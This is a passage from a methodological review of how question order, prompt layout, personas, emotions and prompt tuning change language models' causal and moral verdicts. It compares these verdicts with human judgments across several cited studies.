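Kang tested the same Qwen model on 18 pairs of survey and judgment questions, in both orders, and compared the results with a pattern found in human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when his name came first and 57% when it came after Al Gore's. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The share of respondents who gave the two men different answers was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Kang cites research that found this pattern, called the QQ equality, to hold closely across 72 datasets. A tendency to repeat the first answer would also produce it, as in the invented example above, where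 the causation and blame verdicts differ 42% of the time in either order.

The Qwen model's answers violated the equality by more than Kang's margin of two percentage points in 13 of the 18 pairs. In 12 pairs, changing the question order shifted the probability of at least one answer by more than 30 points, and the model went from almost never giving one answer to almost always giving it. These shifts are far larger than the 7-point shift for Clinton or the 8-point shift for Gore.

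Kang doesn't treat these order effects as evidence of how the model reasons. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer more than 99% probability at most of the points Kang measured. A survey of one very certain respondent can only show no change or a complete reversal, not the shift of a few points that a population can show. The order effects also depended on which option had the letter A. For one pair, the shifts in the two questions added up to 1.56 out of a possible 2 under one assignment of letters and to 0.05 when Kang swapped the letters.

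Neither experiment tested judgments of blame or causation. Their results make it likely that a causation verdict would affect a later blame verdict, but Armstrong's results are not a reliable guide to the direction of the effect in a particular model.

### Which vignette comes first

Order also matters when a prompt contains two vignettes. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. The vignettes covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which makes 21 pairs. The researchers wrote up every pair in six sets of vignettes, from severe to mild, and presented each pair in both orders.

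They then checked whether each set of 21 choices fitted a single ranking. This requires transitivity, so a model that judges physical harm worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, must also judge physical harm worse than disloyalty. Five models and six sets gave 30 comparisons between the two orders, and in 26 of them the order alone changed the ranking or the way the choices violated transitivity. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with three of its six sets unchanged. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second-least bad in the other.

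A ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbouring wrongs swap places, so the 26 out of 30 is not a flip rate. Many choices were also close. A model made all 21 choices in line with one ranking, each with a probability of at least 90%, in only 8 of the 60 tests. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of sampling replies, so chance variation between runs does not explain the changes.

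Presenting both orders reveals this instability, but averaging the results can hide it. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking similar to most people's, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

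### One dilemma, three prompts with the same categories

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested different prompt layouts on their Reddit dilemmas. Their standard prompt put the instructions and the story in a single user message and told the model to give a verdict, then a one-paragraph explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions to the system message, which developers use to set a model's role and rules before the conversation starts. A third removed the instructions and answer categories.

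The sample had 1,200 instances, with 25 stories for each of four verdicts in each of 12 versions (the unedited post and the 11 edits). The table covers only the 100 unedited posts and gives the share of verdicts that differ from those under the standard prompt.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in the system message | No instructions or categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
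| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

When the explanation comes first, it becomes part of the input for the verdict, just as a causation answer becomes part of the input for a later blame question. Putting the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, but the share of cases in which the models blamed one party alone fell only from 71.0% to 67.2%. Comparing only the totals would therefore miss most of the changes.

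Moving the instructions from the user message to the system message made the models more decisive, with 78.8% of verdicts blaming one party alone. GPT-4.1 was affected most, although it was the most consistent of the four models on identical prompts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical in both positions, but the prompts in their appendix differ slightly. For example, only the user message's definition of "no one at fault" includes the statement that nobody needs to be held accountable. The 22.5% figure therefore reflects both the placement and some rewording. The explanation-first prompt kept the definitions word for word, so it is the cleaner test.

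Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that layout changes verdicts more than any edit to the story, but the two experiments used different mixes of verdicts. The layout sample had equal numbers of the four verdicts, whereas over half the verdicts in the edit experiment were "other party at fault", which rarely flips. If each verdict's flip rate in the edit experiment held for a balanced sample, the edits would have flipped about 36% of verdicts, more than the 22.8% for putting the explanation first. That estimate is rough, since those rates do not fit the paper's overall figure. A balanced sample also contains more close calls, so its noise floor is probably higher than the one measured on all the stories.

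Each model gave the same verdict under all three prompts with categories for 58.6% to 67.8% of the 1,200 edited and unedited instances. The paper's abstract reports only 35.7% agreement "across all three protocols", a figure that seems to include the prompt without categories.

### Removing the answer categories

Without instructions, the model received only the post, as if someone had pasted it into a chatbot. On the 100 unedited posts, 51% to 55% of verdicts differed from those given with categories, depending on which of the three prompts was the comparison. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another 21.0% of replies gave no verdict, compared with 2.0% or less when the models had categories and either explained first or got their instructions in the system message. Even if all the replies without a verdict would otherwise have blamed the narrator,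 they would explain only 21 points of the 29-point drop.

These figures depend on a classifier, because someone has to turn free text into one of five verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini did this, and two people classified a sample of replies to check the method. They agreed on 66.1% of the sample. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

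Here κ measures agreement between raters and is unrelated to Armstrong's κ. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two raters' κ was 0.57, which is only moderate. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one rater on 47.5% of replies and with the other on 55.9%. It found no verdict in 40% of the replies, whereas the raters found none in 15% to 19%.

The sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, so the classifier probably did better on the other replies. Still, some of the 55% must come from misclassified replies, and the true share without a verdict is probably below 21.0%. The raters agreed much more often on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all (88.7%, κ = 0.76), and the classifier did about as well on that question. The shift away from blaming the narrator is therefore more reliable than the 55% figure. Across all 1,200 instances, removing the categories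 changed 775 replies from blaming the narrator to not blaming them, and 100 the other way.

The prompt without categories also sets a different task. A reply that comforts the narrator and suggests an apology may leave out blame without denying it. Nearly all the free-text replies in Huang's study stated a clear choice, but Huang had told the models they had to decide.

### Reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that deliberation does not remove the effect of prompt layout on verdicts. Layout should matter less for reasoning models, because they deliberate before reaching a verdict even when the prompt asks for the verdict first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 instances to four such models under the three prompts with categories and report an overall flip rate of 19.4%, which they consider similar to the 22% to 28% for ordinary models.

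The paper doesn't define the 19.4% clearly, and it both breaks the figure down by type of story edit and compares it with layout changes. Agreement across the three prompts is easier to interpret.

| Ordinary model | Same verdict under all three prompts | Reasoning model | Same verdict under all three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 69.2% |
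| DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% | DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6% | QwQ-32B | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | o3-mini | 78.4% |

Only the Claude and DeepSeek comparisons use the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Their gains of 1.4 and 2.7 points are smaller than the sampling error, about 4 points for samples of this size. The much larger gain for o3-mini could come from its reasoning or from any other difference between it and GPT-4.1. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may be steadier.

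The written reasoning did help identify unstable verdicts. When a model questioned its own conclusion under all three prompts, its three verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Different models tended to question themselves on the same stories, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the lower agreement mainly to the difficulty of those stories rather than to the self-questioning. Reasoning had weakened the Claude models' lean toward "no" in Huang's experiments, but in these tests it did little to reduce Claude's sensitivity to layout. Similarly, making people reflect for 15 seconds had left their order effects unchanged.

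## Assigned personas and emotional states

A researcher can tell the model that it is a 60-year-old man from Nigeria, or that it is angry, before asking whether Billy is to blame. A persona instruction tells the model who it is or whose view to take. Most of the evidence on personas concerns moral verdicts, and the evidence on causation comes from one experiment on two models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

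### What a persona instruction changes

A model chooses each token on the basis of all the text before it. *Sparks of Rationality* expresses this as

w_t = f(c, w_1 … w_(t−1))

where f is the model, c is the prompt, and w_1 to w_(t−1) are the tokens the model has already written. A persona instruction p goes in front of the prompt:

w_t = f(p + c, w_1 … w_(t−1))

Here, + means joining two texts. The model f and every sentence about the horse stay the same. The instruction changes which continuations are likely, because strict and lenient people write different things about the same accident.

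Rewording the story changes c and may also change the evidence about Billy. Telling the model that it is a 60-year-old Nigerian gives it no evidence about him, so a changed verdict is useful only if the researcher wants such a person's view and such people do judge differently.

### Twenty-five personas on GPT-3.5

For MoCa, Nie and colleagues tested personas on two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They took 25 one-line descriptions, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist," from a collection of invented members of online communities. They chose communities whose members mostly had political or ideological descriptions. They put one description before the question, read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and scored agreement with people as before. The table shows the results for text-davinci-002.

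| | Causal agreement | Causal error | Moral agreement | Moral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 37.8% | 0.31 | 32.3% | 0.30 |
| Best persona | 42.0% | 0.30 | 37.1% | 0.27 |
| Worst persona | 36.8% | 0.29 | 18.5% | 0.46 |

Error here is the mean absolute distance from the human share. For text-davinci-003, causal agreement ranged from 37.2% to 42.7%, and moral agreement had the same range as in the table. The best persona on the moral stories was "Allen Lee is a really cool guy", and the worst was an anti-vaccine activist.

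Each persona judged the same stories, so the 18.6-point gap between the best and worst personas means that at least 11 of the 62 moral stories changed class. The 5.2-point causal gap requires only 7 changes in 144 stories. The true numbers could be higher, because a match gained on one story offsets a match lost on another.

Part of this contrast comes from the mix of correct answers in each set of stories. Answering "yes" to every moral story would score 37.1%, the same as the best persona, while answering "no" to every one would score 16.1%. On the causal stories, these strategies would score 33.3% and 34.7%. A persona that pushed every answer toward "yes" or "no" could therefore change the moral score a great deal while barely changing the causal score.

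The error column is better evidence that the causal answers were steadier. A strong push toward one answer would usually raise the error, but the causal error stayed near 0.30, while the moral error rose to 0.46 with the worst persona. With that persona, the model still separated the clear "yes" stories from the clear "no" stories as well as it did with the best one (AUC of 0.58 for both), so the two personas probably differed mainly in how readily the model said yes.

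Causal answers may depend more on facts stated in the story, such as whether Billy had permission to climb on. A person's politics has less bearing on such facts than on whether it is right to kill one person to save five. The test was also narrow. None of the 25 descriptions concerned how to think about causes, and none told the model to answer as the person described, so it could have treated Jane Smith as a bystander in the story. Telling the model to judge as an insurance assessor, who has to list every contributing factor, might change causal verdicts more.

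The experiment may also provide evidence about only one model. The two models' published results with personas are almost identical, even though their errors on the moral stories without a persona were 0.30 and 0.51. This could mean that one model's figures appear twice.

### Personas in everyday conflicts

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) directly tested how personas affect blame ratings. They used 131 conflicts between friends, partners and relatives from r/AmItheAsshole. In each case, equal numbers of human judges had blamed the author and the other party. GPT-4o rewrote the posts as stories of about 200 words, and four models rated who was more to blame, from 1 (the author) to 5 (the others). The human midpoint of 3 represents an evenly split vote on the original posts, not on the rewritten stories.

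Each persona had six attributes: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The personality attribute set one of five traits, such as openness or agreeableness, to high or low and left the others neutral. The researchers drew 500 personas at random from the 10,800 possible combinations. They prompted the model to judge entirely from the persona's perspective and to reflect every aspect of its identity. The table shows the main differences they report.

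| Attribute | Blamed the author more | Blamed the author less |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older | Younger |
| Gender | Male | Female, non-binary |
| Country | China | France |
| Social class | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Political ideology | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
| Personality | High conscientiousness | High openness, high agreeableness |

Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Statistical significance is a weak guide to the size of these effects because each model gave 65,500 ratings (500 personas times 131 stories). If the test treated every rating as independent, a difference of about 0.03 points between two ideologies would have been significant.

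The two strongest attributes also overlap. The description of high openness included "your views are liberal", and the one for low openness described the model as tending to be conservative. The description of low agreeableness listed "immorality" among the person's qualities, while the one for high agreeableness described the persona as "a moral compass". These descriptions add political and moral content to the traits, so some of the personality effect may come from the researchers' wording.

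Liu and colleagues note that the pattern broadly matches psychological research on people. But their dataset doesn't include the human judges' age, country or politics, so they couldn't check whether the French personas judge as French people do.

### Degree or direction

Liu and colleagues conclude that personas change the degree of blame and not its direction. Without a persona, the average rating was 2.86 for GPT-4o, 2.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.61 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, and the averages for every persona group in these models were also below 3. Qwen3-235B leaned the other way, with 3.15 and higher ratings when it had a persona. (The caption of its chart puts all its averages below 3, which contradicts the text and looks like a copying error.)

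So the average verdict usually stayed on the same side of the midpoint. Further tests with 100 of the personas showed that this depends on the rest of the prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.86 | 2.61 |
| Persona, judging as an outsider | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The same, with the two options in reverse order | 2.59 | 3.05 |
| Persona, imagining itself as the narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
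| Persona, imagining itself as the narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Reversing the order of the options moved LLaMA's average by 0.34 points, taking it just past the midpoint. This shift was more than three times the difference between having a persona and having none. The personas did not change the direction of LLaMA's lean, which depended partly on option order.

Telling the models to imagine themselves as one of the people in the conflict reversed the direction of the effect in both. This is also a persona instruction, but it places the model on one side of the conflict. As the researchers expected, both models shifted blame to the other party.

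An average rating can also stay on the same side of the scale while many individual verdicts switch sides. Suppose a model gives only ratings of 2 and 4, where 4 blames the other party. An average of 2.86 then means that it blames the other party in 43% of cases, and an average of 2.72 means 36%. The drop of 0.14 looks like a small change of degree, but at least 7 in 100 verdicts must have switched sides to produce it.

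In the second half of the study, pairs of personas with conflicting verdicts debate each other. The pool of such pairs has 8.84 million persona entries. If each pair supplies two entries and the counts come from one model, 27% of all possible pairs conflicted. The paper doesn't specify how far apart two ratings had to be to count as a conflict, so some of these pairs may have differed only in degree.

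### Disagreement between personas and between reruns

Personas can also disagree by chance. Suppose that as persona A a model blames Billy 70% of the time, and as persona B 50% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If a and b are the two probabilities, two runs with different personas disagree with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

Two runs of persona A disagree 42% of the time and two runs of persona B disagree 50% of the time, which averages 46%. A run of A and a run of B disagree 50% of the time. The gap between this rate and the average always equals (a − b)², where a and b are the two personas' probabilities of giving the same one of two possible answers. A 20-point difference between the personas therefore adds only four points of disagreement. A researcher who never reran a persona would see the two disagree half the time and could easily attribute all of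 it to the personas.

Liu and colleagues do not compare personas with reruns of the same persona, but their figures suggest that chance affects the ratings. In the debates, the average log-probability of a model's first rating was about −0.28, which corresponds to a probability of about 76%. The model could have given another rating fairly often, even with the same persona and written reasoning. A full rerun would add variation by producing new reasoning. However, the debates involve only conflicting pairs, so they probably contain more close calls than the rest of the data.

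### A narrator with feelings

An emotion can be part of the story a model judges or part of the model's instructions. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* puts it in the story. GPT-5.1 chose emotions and added them to situations such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. One version began "Feeling joy" and another began "Feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how morally acceptable each version was on a 7-point scale.

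The first two columns of results below come from 4,678 everyday situations on which people's norms differ. The last two come from a separate set of claims about what someone deserves, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your partner to buy you dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him.

| Model | Shift, positive emotion | Shift, negative emotion | Groups reversed, positive | Groups reversed, negative |
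|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

The paper's headline figures, a shift of up to 1.21 points and up to 20% of binary judgments reversed, come from two small models. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

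The 20% also counts groups of claims rather than single verdicts. For each group, the researchers computed the gap

G = average rating of the reasonable claims − average rating of the unreasonable claims

and counted a reversal when its sign changed. If the averages go from 5.5 and 3.0 to 4.0 and 4.5, G goes from +2.5 to −0.5. By this rule, a gap that shrinks to exactly zero also counts, and so does a case in which the model first had the order wrong and the emotion put it right. The researchers did not subtract a noise floor, so a reversal rate of 3% or 4% may include some chance changes.

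The prompt may have encouraged the shifts, because it asked the models to consider how much acceptability changed with the emotion and to compare each new version with the original. The models might have paid less attention to the emotion if they had rated each version in a separate conversation.

Some shifts are also sensible. Remorse tended to raise acceptability even though it is a negative emotion, and all four people who rated a sample of 100 situations reacted the same way. A remorseful narrator admits doing wrong, which is evidence about the narrator. Such opposite effects partly cancel in the table, and excluding remorse changes GPT-5.1's shift for negative emotions from −0.24 to −0.47.

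The researchers conclude that people do not show the models' pattern. The four human raters gave an average of 3.82 to the original situations, 4.02 to those with a positive emotion and 4.07 to those with a negative one. These shifts are about as large as GPT-5.1's, but negative emotions raised the human average and lowered GPT-5.1's. Four people are too few to establish a human pattern, especially as negative emotions lowered one rater's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85.

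### An angry model

*Sparks of Rationality* assigns the emotion to the model, in two ways. One is a prompt that tells the model to pretend it feels a certain emotion, often with examples of emotional text. The other adds a vector to the model's internal activity as it processes each token:

h̃ = h + β · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's state at one layer, v is a direction that separates, say, angry text from neutral text, and β sets the strength. The prompt stays the same, so the model has no instruction to interpret.

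In the negligence and crime stories, the researchers found that Qwen3-4B gave harsher punishments when they steered it toward anger. Psychologists have found that anger does the same in people and also raises their blame ratings. The main text doesn't report the model's blame ratings separately, so it doesn't establish that anger made the model blame anyone more. In a test on general moral stories, disgust raised condemnation with both methods, and the model still judged acts more harshly when it rated them as more harmful.

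Telling a model to feel an emotion often exaggerated the emotion's effects. Fear makes people gamble less, but a model told to feel even mild fear never gambled. Its written reasoning suggests that this happened because it recognized that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, then worked out what a frightened person would choose. A persona result can thus measure the model's idea of how such a person behaves, which may be a caricature. Emotions also affect people's judgment more when their source is not obvious, whereas the prompt names the emotion outright.

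The emotion vectors produced shifts that were more gradual and more human-like, but smaller and less reliable. They can also confuse the model. When Qwen3-8B was steered with a strong fear vector and asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, its output lost track of the question and turned to whether it had to say which option was worse. A changed blame rating under strong steering could come from such confusion as well as from the emotion.

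### Neutral role lines

Even a role line as bland as "You are a helpful assistant" may affect a model's answers. In Armstrong's experiment on general yes/no questions, this role and that of a survey respondent produced very different carry-over from one answer to the next. A role line could similarly affect a blame verdict that follows a causation verdict.

The nearest evidence on causation comes from Nie and colleagues, who used a program to search for helpful opening lines. For the causal stories, the best lines only praised the person answering, an invented man called James, as a "very honest person" for text-davinci-002 and a "trustworthy source" for text-davinci-003. Causal agreement rose from 37.8% to 38.5% in the first model and fell from 41.3% to 40.6% in the second. These tiny changes can't be attributed to the role line alone, because the search also reworded the request for an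 answer and the researchers left out the five stories they had used for the search.

Leaving out the persona does not remove the role either. The judging prompt in Liu and colleagues' study tells the model that it is "an impartial, third-person observer" and asks it to reflect its identity and values. Without a persona, GPT-4o's rating of 2.86 is higher than the average for every group of personas, while LLaMA's and Qwen3's ratings are lower than those with a persona. Treating the default as an average person's view would therefore make GPT-4o look too lenient toward the author and the other two models too harsh, compared with their own personas.

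## How much human-model agreement depends on one prompt

GPT-4's 43.1% agreement with people on MoCa's causal stories depends on the form of the prompt as well as on the model and the stories, so a different prompt can give the same model a different score. A prompt can also make agreement look higher than it is if it pushes verdicts toward the answer most people happen to give, if the researcher picked it because its results agreed with people's, or if the people and the model answered different questions.

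### A lean that matches the majority

MoCa's clear moral stories are mostly labeled "yes", while its clear causal stories are split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". A persona, question wording or option order that pulls answers toward "yes" can therefore raise agreement on the moral stories and barely change it on the causal ones.

Cheung and colleagues found a tendency to answer "no" in models but not in people, so the bias doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. Oh and Demberg similarly objected to the Moral Machine comparisons because the apparent preferences depended partly on the option labels.

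### Searching for a prompt that agrees

Nie and colleagues searched for opening lines about James, an invented person. They showed GPT-3.5 models five stories with answers attributed to him and had the models complete the sentence "James is a", which produced 200 candidate descriptions. They scored each description by how probable it made the right answers to the five stories, then tested the highest-scoring one on the other stories. The search made almost no difference on the causal stories.

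On the moral stories, the best prompt for text-davinci-002 was "James is a consequentialist." (A consequentialist judges acts by their outcomes.) Agreement rose from 32.3% (20 of all 62 stories) to 40.4% (which fits 23 of the 57 stories that remained after the search). Without the prompt, the model must have matched between 15 and 20 of those 57, so the gain on them is between three and eight stories. The margin of error on the new score is 8.8 points, or about five stories.

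The same prompt lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.46. The model had been fairly good at separating clear "yes" stories from clear "no" stories, but with the prompt it did slightly worse than guessing. Both changes are possible because nearly half the moral stories are ambiguous. If a prompt moves the model's probabilities toward the middle, they will match human judgments on more of those stories, even if the model can no longer tell the clear ones apart.

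The search for a description to give text-davinci-003 failed more clearly. The winning description called James a utilitarian and added that "his answer to all of the questions is yes". With it, the model gave the five correct answers a probability of almost 1, so all five were probably "yes". Agreement on the other stories rose from 20.2% to 33.3%, but the AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.50, the value for a model that always answers yes.

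Nie and colleagues do not conclude that people are consequentialists. In one of their stories, killing five children in an orphanage would save hundreds of others during the Second World War. Participants overwhelmingly rejected the killing, although a consequentialist would have to accept it.

### The best of 25 prompts

Nie and colleagues tested the winning prompts on stories that had played no part in the search. A researcher who tries many prompts on the same stories and reports the best score has no such protection. If a prompt's true agreement is p and there are K stories, chance in the choice of stories gives the score a standard error of

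√(p(1 − p) / K)

An agreement rate of 29% measured on 62 stories has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. If 25 prompts all had a true agreement of 29% and each were tested on its own set of 62 stories, the best score would be about two standard errors above the average, at roughly 40%, and the worst would be near 18%. With 200 prompts, the best would reach about 45%.

MoCa's 25 personas averaged 28.9% on the moral stories and ranged from 18.5% to 37.1%. That looks like the range chance alone would produce if the scores were independent, but they are not, because every persona judged the same 62 stories. A story with an odd human label lowers nearly all of their scores. If the personas had given identical verdicts, their scores would have been identical too, however few stories there were.

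The choice of stories affects the gap between two personas only through the stories where one persona matches people's answers and the other does not. If there are D such stories out of K and the two personas are equally good, the gap has a standard error of √D / K. The gap between the best and worst personas was 18.6 points, or about 12 stories. The published scores do not include D. If D is 12, the standard error is 5.6 points and the gap is 3.3 times as large. If D is 30, the standard error is 8.8 points and the gap is only 2.1 times as large, which is unremarkable for the best and worst of 25 personas.

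The range of agreement across personas shows that a persona line can change verdicts. Rerun noise can't explain the range, because the researchers read the probabilities directly. But "Allen Lee is a really cool guy" might not be the best persona again on 62 new stories, and reporting its 37.1% agreement alone would overstate the typical persona's agreement by eight percentage points.

### Tuning prompts on BIG-Bench's causal task

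Prompt-tuning researchers try to maximise agreement. *SCULPT* (Kumar, Venkata and colleagues, 2024) tuned prompts for several tasks, including the causal-judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard. One model criticises the current prompt based on the errors it produces, another edits the prompt, and the best versions go on to the next round. Every tuning method in the comparison could try 384 candidate prompts.

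The score was macro F1, which averages the model's performance on "yes" and "no" questions with equal weight. GPT-4o scored 71.1 with the starting prompt. Five existing tuning methods scored between 68.9 and 72.7, and two of them scored below the starting prompt. Five versions of the new method scored between 75.1 and 76.9.

The task has only 187 questions. A score near 71% on all of them would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the actual test set was smaller because some questions were used for tuning. The older methods changed the score by much less than that. The new method's gains of 4 to 6 points are more convincing, because all five versions beat all the older methods and each figure is an average over several prompts and three trials. Further rounds of editing led to overfitting, in which the prompt improves on the tuning questions but gets worse on others.

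A tuned score measures how far a prompt can steer GPT-4o toward the majority's answers when the researcher already knows those answers, so it is weak evidence that the model shares people's intuitions about causes. The task also mixes two kinds of question. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* reports that 141 ask about causation and 46 ask whether someone acted intentionally.

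### People and models with different questions

The labels in a benchmark like this often come from people who answered a different question. Nie and colleagues submitted an earlier version of their stories to BIG-Bench. When they first transcribed the published experiments, they converted average ratings to "yes" or "no", sometimes reading the averages off a bar chart. The experiments used different scales. In one, the average causal ratings for two versions of a story were 3.25 and 4.18, and in another they were 35.33 and −3.44.

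A model that answers "Did Billy cause the horse to break?" may be compared with people who rated how much he caused it. If their average rating was just above the cutoff, the label is "yes", and a model that says "no" is scored as fully wrong. For MoCa, Nie and colleagues removed most of this problem by collecting new yes/no answers from people. A smaller difference remained, because the chat models could reply "not sure" and the human participants could not.

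### Scenarios that differ by a word

The highest agreement figures in this field are for moral ratings. In 2023 Danica Dillion and three colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Many researchers took this as a sign that models could stand in for human participants.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed one or a few words in each, which kept the text similar but altered its meaning. After exclusions, 374 Americans rated either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 ("extremely unethical") to +4 ("extremely ethical"). Four models rated both sets ten times. One of them, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

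| Original act | Reworded act | People's average | GPT-4 (mini) average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | ...to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running in a marathon to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | ...rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
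| Setting traps to kill stray cats | ...to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

When the scenarios were reworded in ways that changed their meaning, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4 and 1.25 for CENTAUR. Each model's correlation with people's ratings fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The models' ratings should have changed here because the meaning did, whereas in most of the earlier experiments a changed rating was the warning sign. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise much more reliably to texts with similar words than to texts with similar meanings.

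The correlations for the original scenarios are also less impressive than they look. People's average ratings were between 2.4 and 3.4 for 16 of the acts and between about −3.5 and −2 for the other 14. Calculating from these averages gives a correlation of 0.99 between people and a rater that scores every good act +1 and every bad one −1. The models could therefore get a high correlation just by telling good acts from bad ones. People's averages for the reworded acts were much closer together, so crude sorting no longer helped, which must explain some of the drop in correlation.

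Correlation also does not measure how far apart the ratings are. GPT-4's ratings had a 0.99 correlation with people's, but they were more extreme on 29 of the 30 original scenarios and differed from people's by an average of about 0.9 points on the nine-point scale.

### The reply: confusing scenarios

Dillion, two of the 2023 co-authors and others answered the criticism in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, June 2026). They argue that several reworded scenarios make little sense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, so people's average ratings are a poor target for any model. New participants gave the reworded scenarios an average confusion rating of 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals, and disagreed more about how moral the reworded acts were.

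The researchers then tested how much of the models' extra error on the reworded scenarios could be explained by confusion and by disagreement among people. Their four models were off by 1.08 points more on these scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63, and also adjusting for disagreement reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

That last step is weak evidence that the gap is gone. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with either no gap or the full original gap. The adjustment may also remove real failures. People disagreed most about the scenario of freeing rightfully convicted prisoners, which is an odd cause but clearly worded. If models do badly on contested questions, adjusting for disagreement hides part of what a researcher needs to know, and Dillion and colleagues accept that they cannot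 rule this out.

Their stronger evidence comes from new scenarios. They rewrote 72 of the 2023 scenarios, changing who was harmed or helped, how vulnerable that person was or what the agent intended. A sample of 727 people, matched to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, judged all this material much less confusing, with an average of 1.58 for the new versions. The correlations of GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B with people were between 0.97 and 0.98 on the old scenarios and between 0.89 and 0.95 on the new ones. The average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could be chance.

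Even GPT-3.5 reached 0.89 on the new scenarios, so better models do not fully explain the contrast with the 2025 result. The choice of scenarios matters a great deal. But both teams changed the meaning of the text, and Dillion and colleagues note that they did not test changes of format or surface wording. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models would give the same ratings if the options were reversed or the question rephrased.

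### Asking for proportions

Researchers often run one prompt hundreds of times and treat the answers as a simulated population, but the answers usually vary far too little. In the second half of their reply, Dillion and colleagues instead tried to capture disagreement among people by asking the models to estimate what share of people would choose each point on the scale, or the average and spread of people's answers.

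The table gives the total variation distance between human and model answers for the 144 moral scenarios and for 36 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme. This distance is the share of a model's answers that would have to move to another option to match the distribution of human answers. If 80% of people say that Billy caused the horse to break and a model gives that answer in every run, the distance is 0.20. The full survey set had 38 beliefs and 32 countries, and the figures here pool the countries.

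| What the researchers asked for | GPT-5, scenarios | Qwen-3-32B, scenarios | GPT-4.1, family beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, repeated 500 times | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Share of people at each point | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Average and spread | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Mean of the last two estimates | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

GPT-5's distance halved and GPT-4.1's fell by three quarters. These gains are too large to come from picking the best of a few methods. But the best new method differed between models, and Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, so a researcher with a new model and no human data wouldn't know which method to trust.

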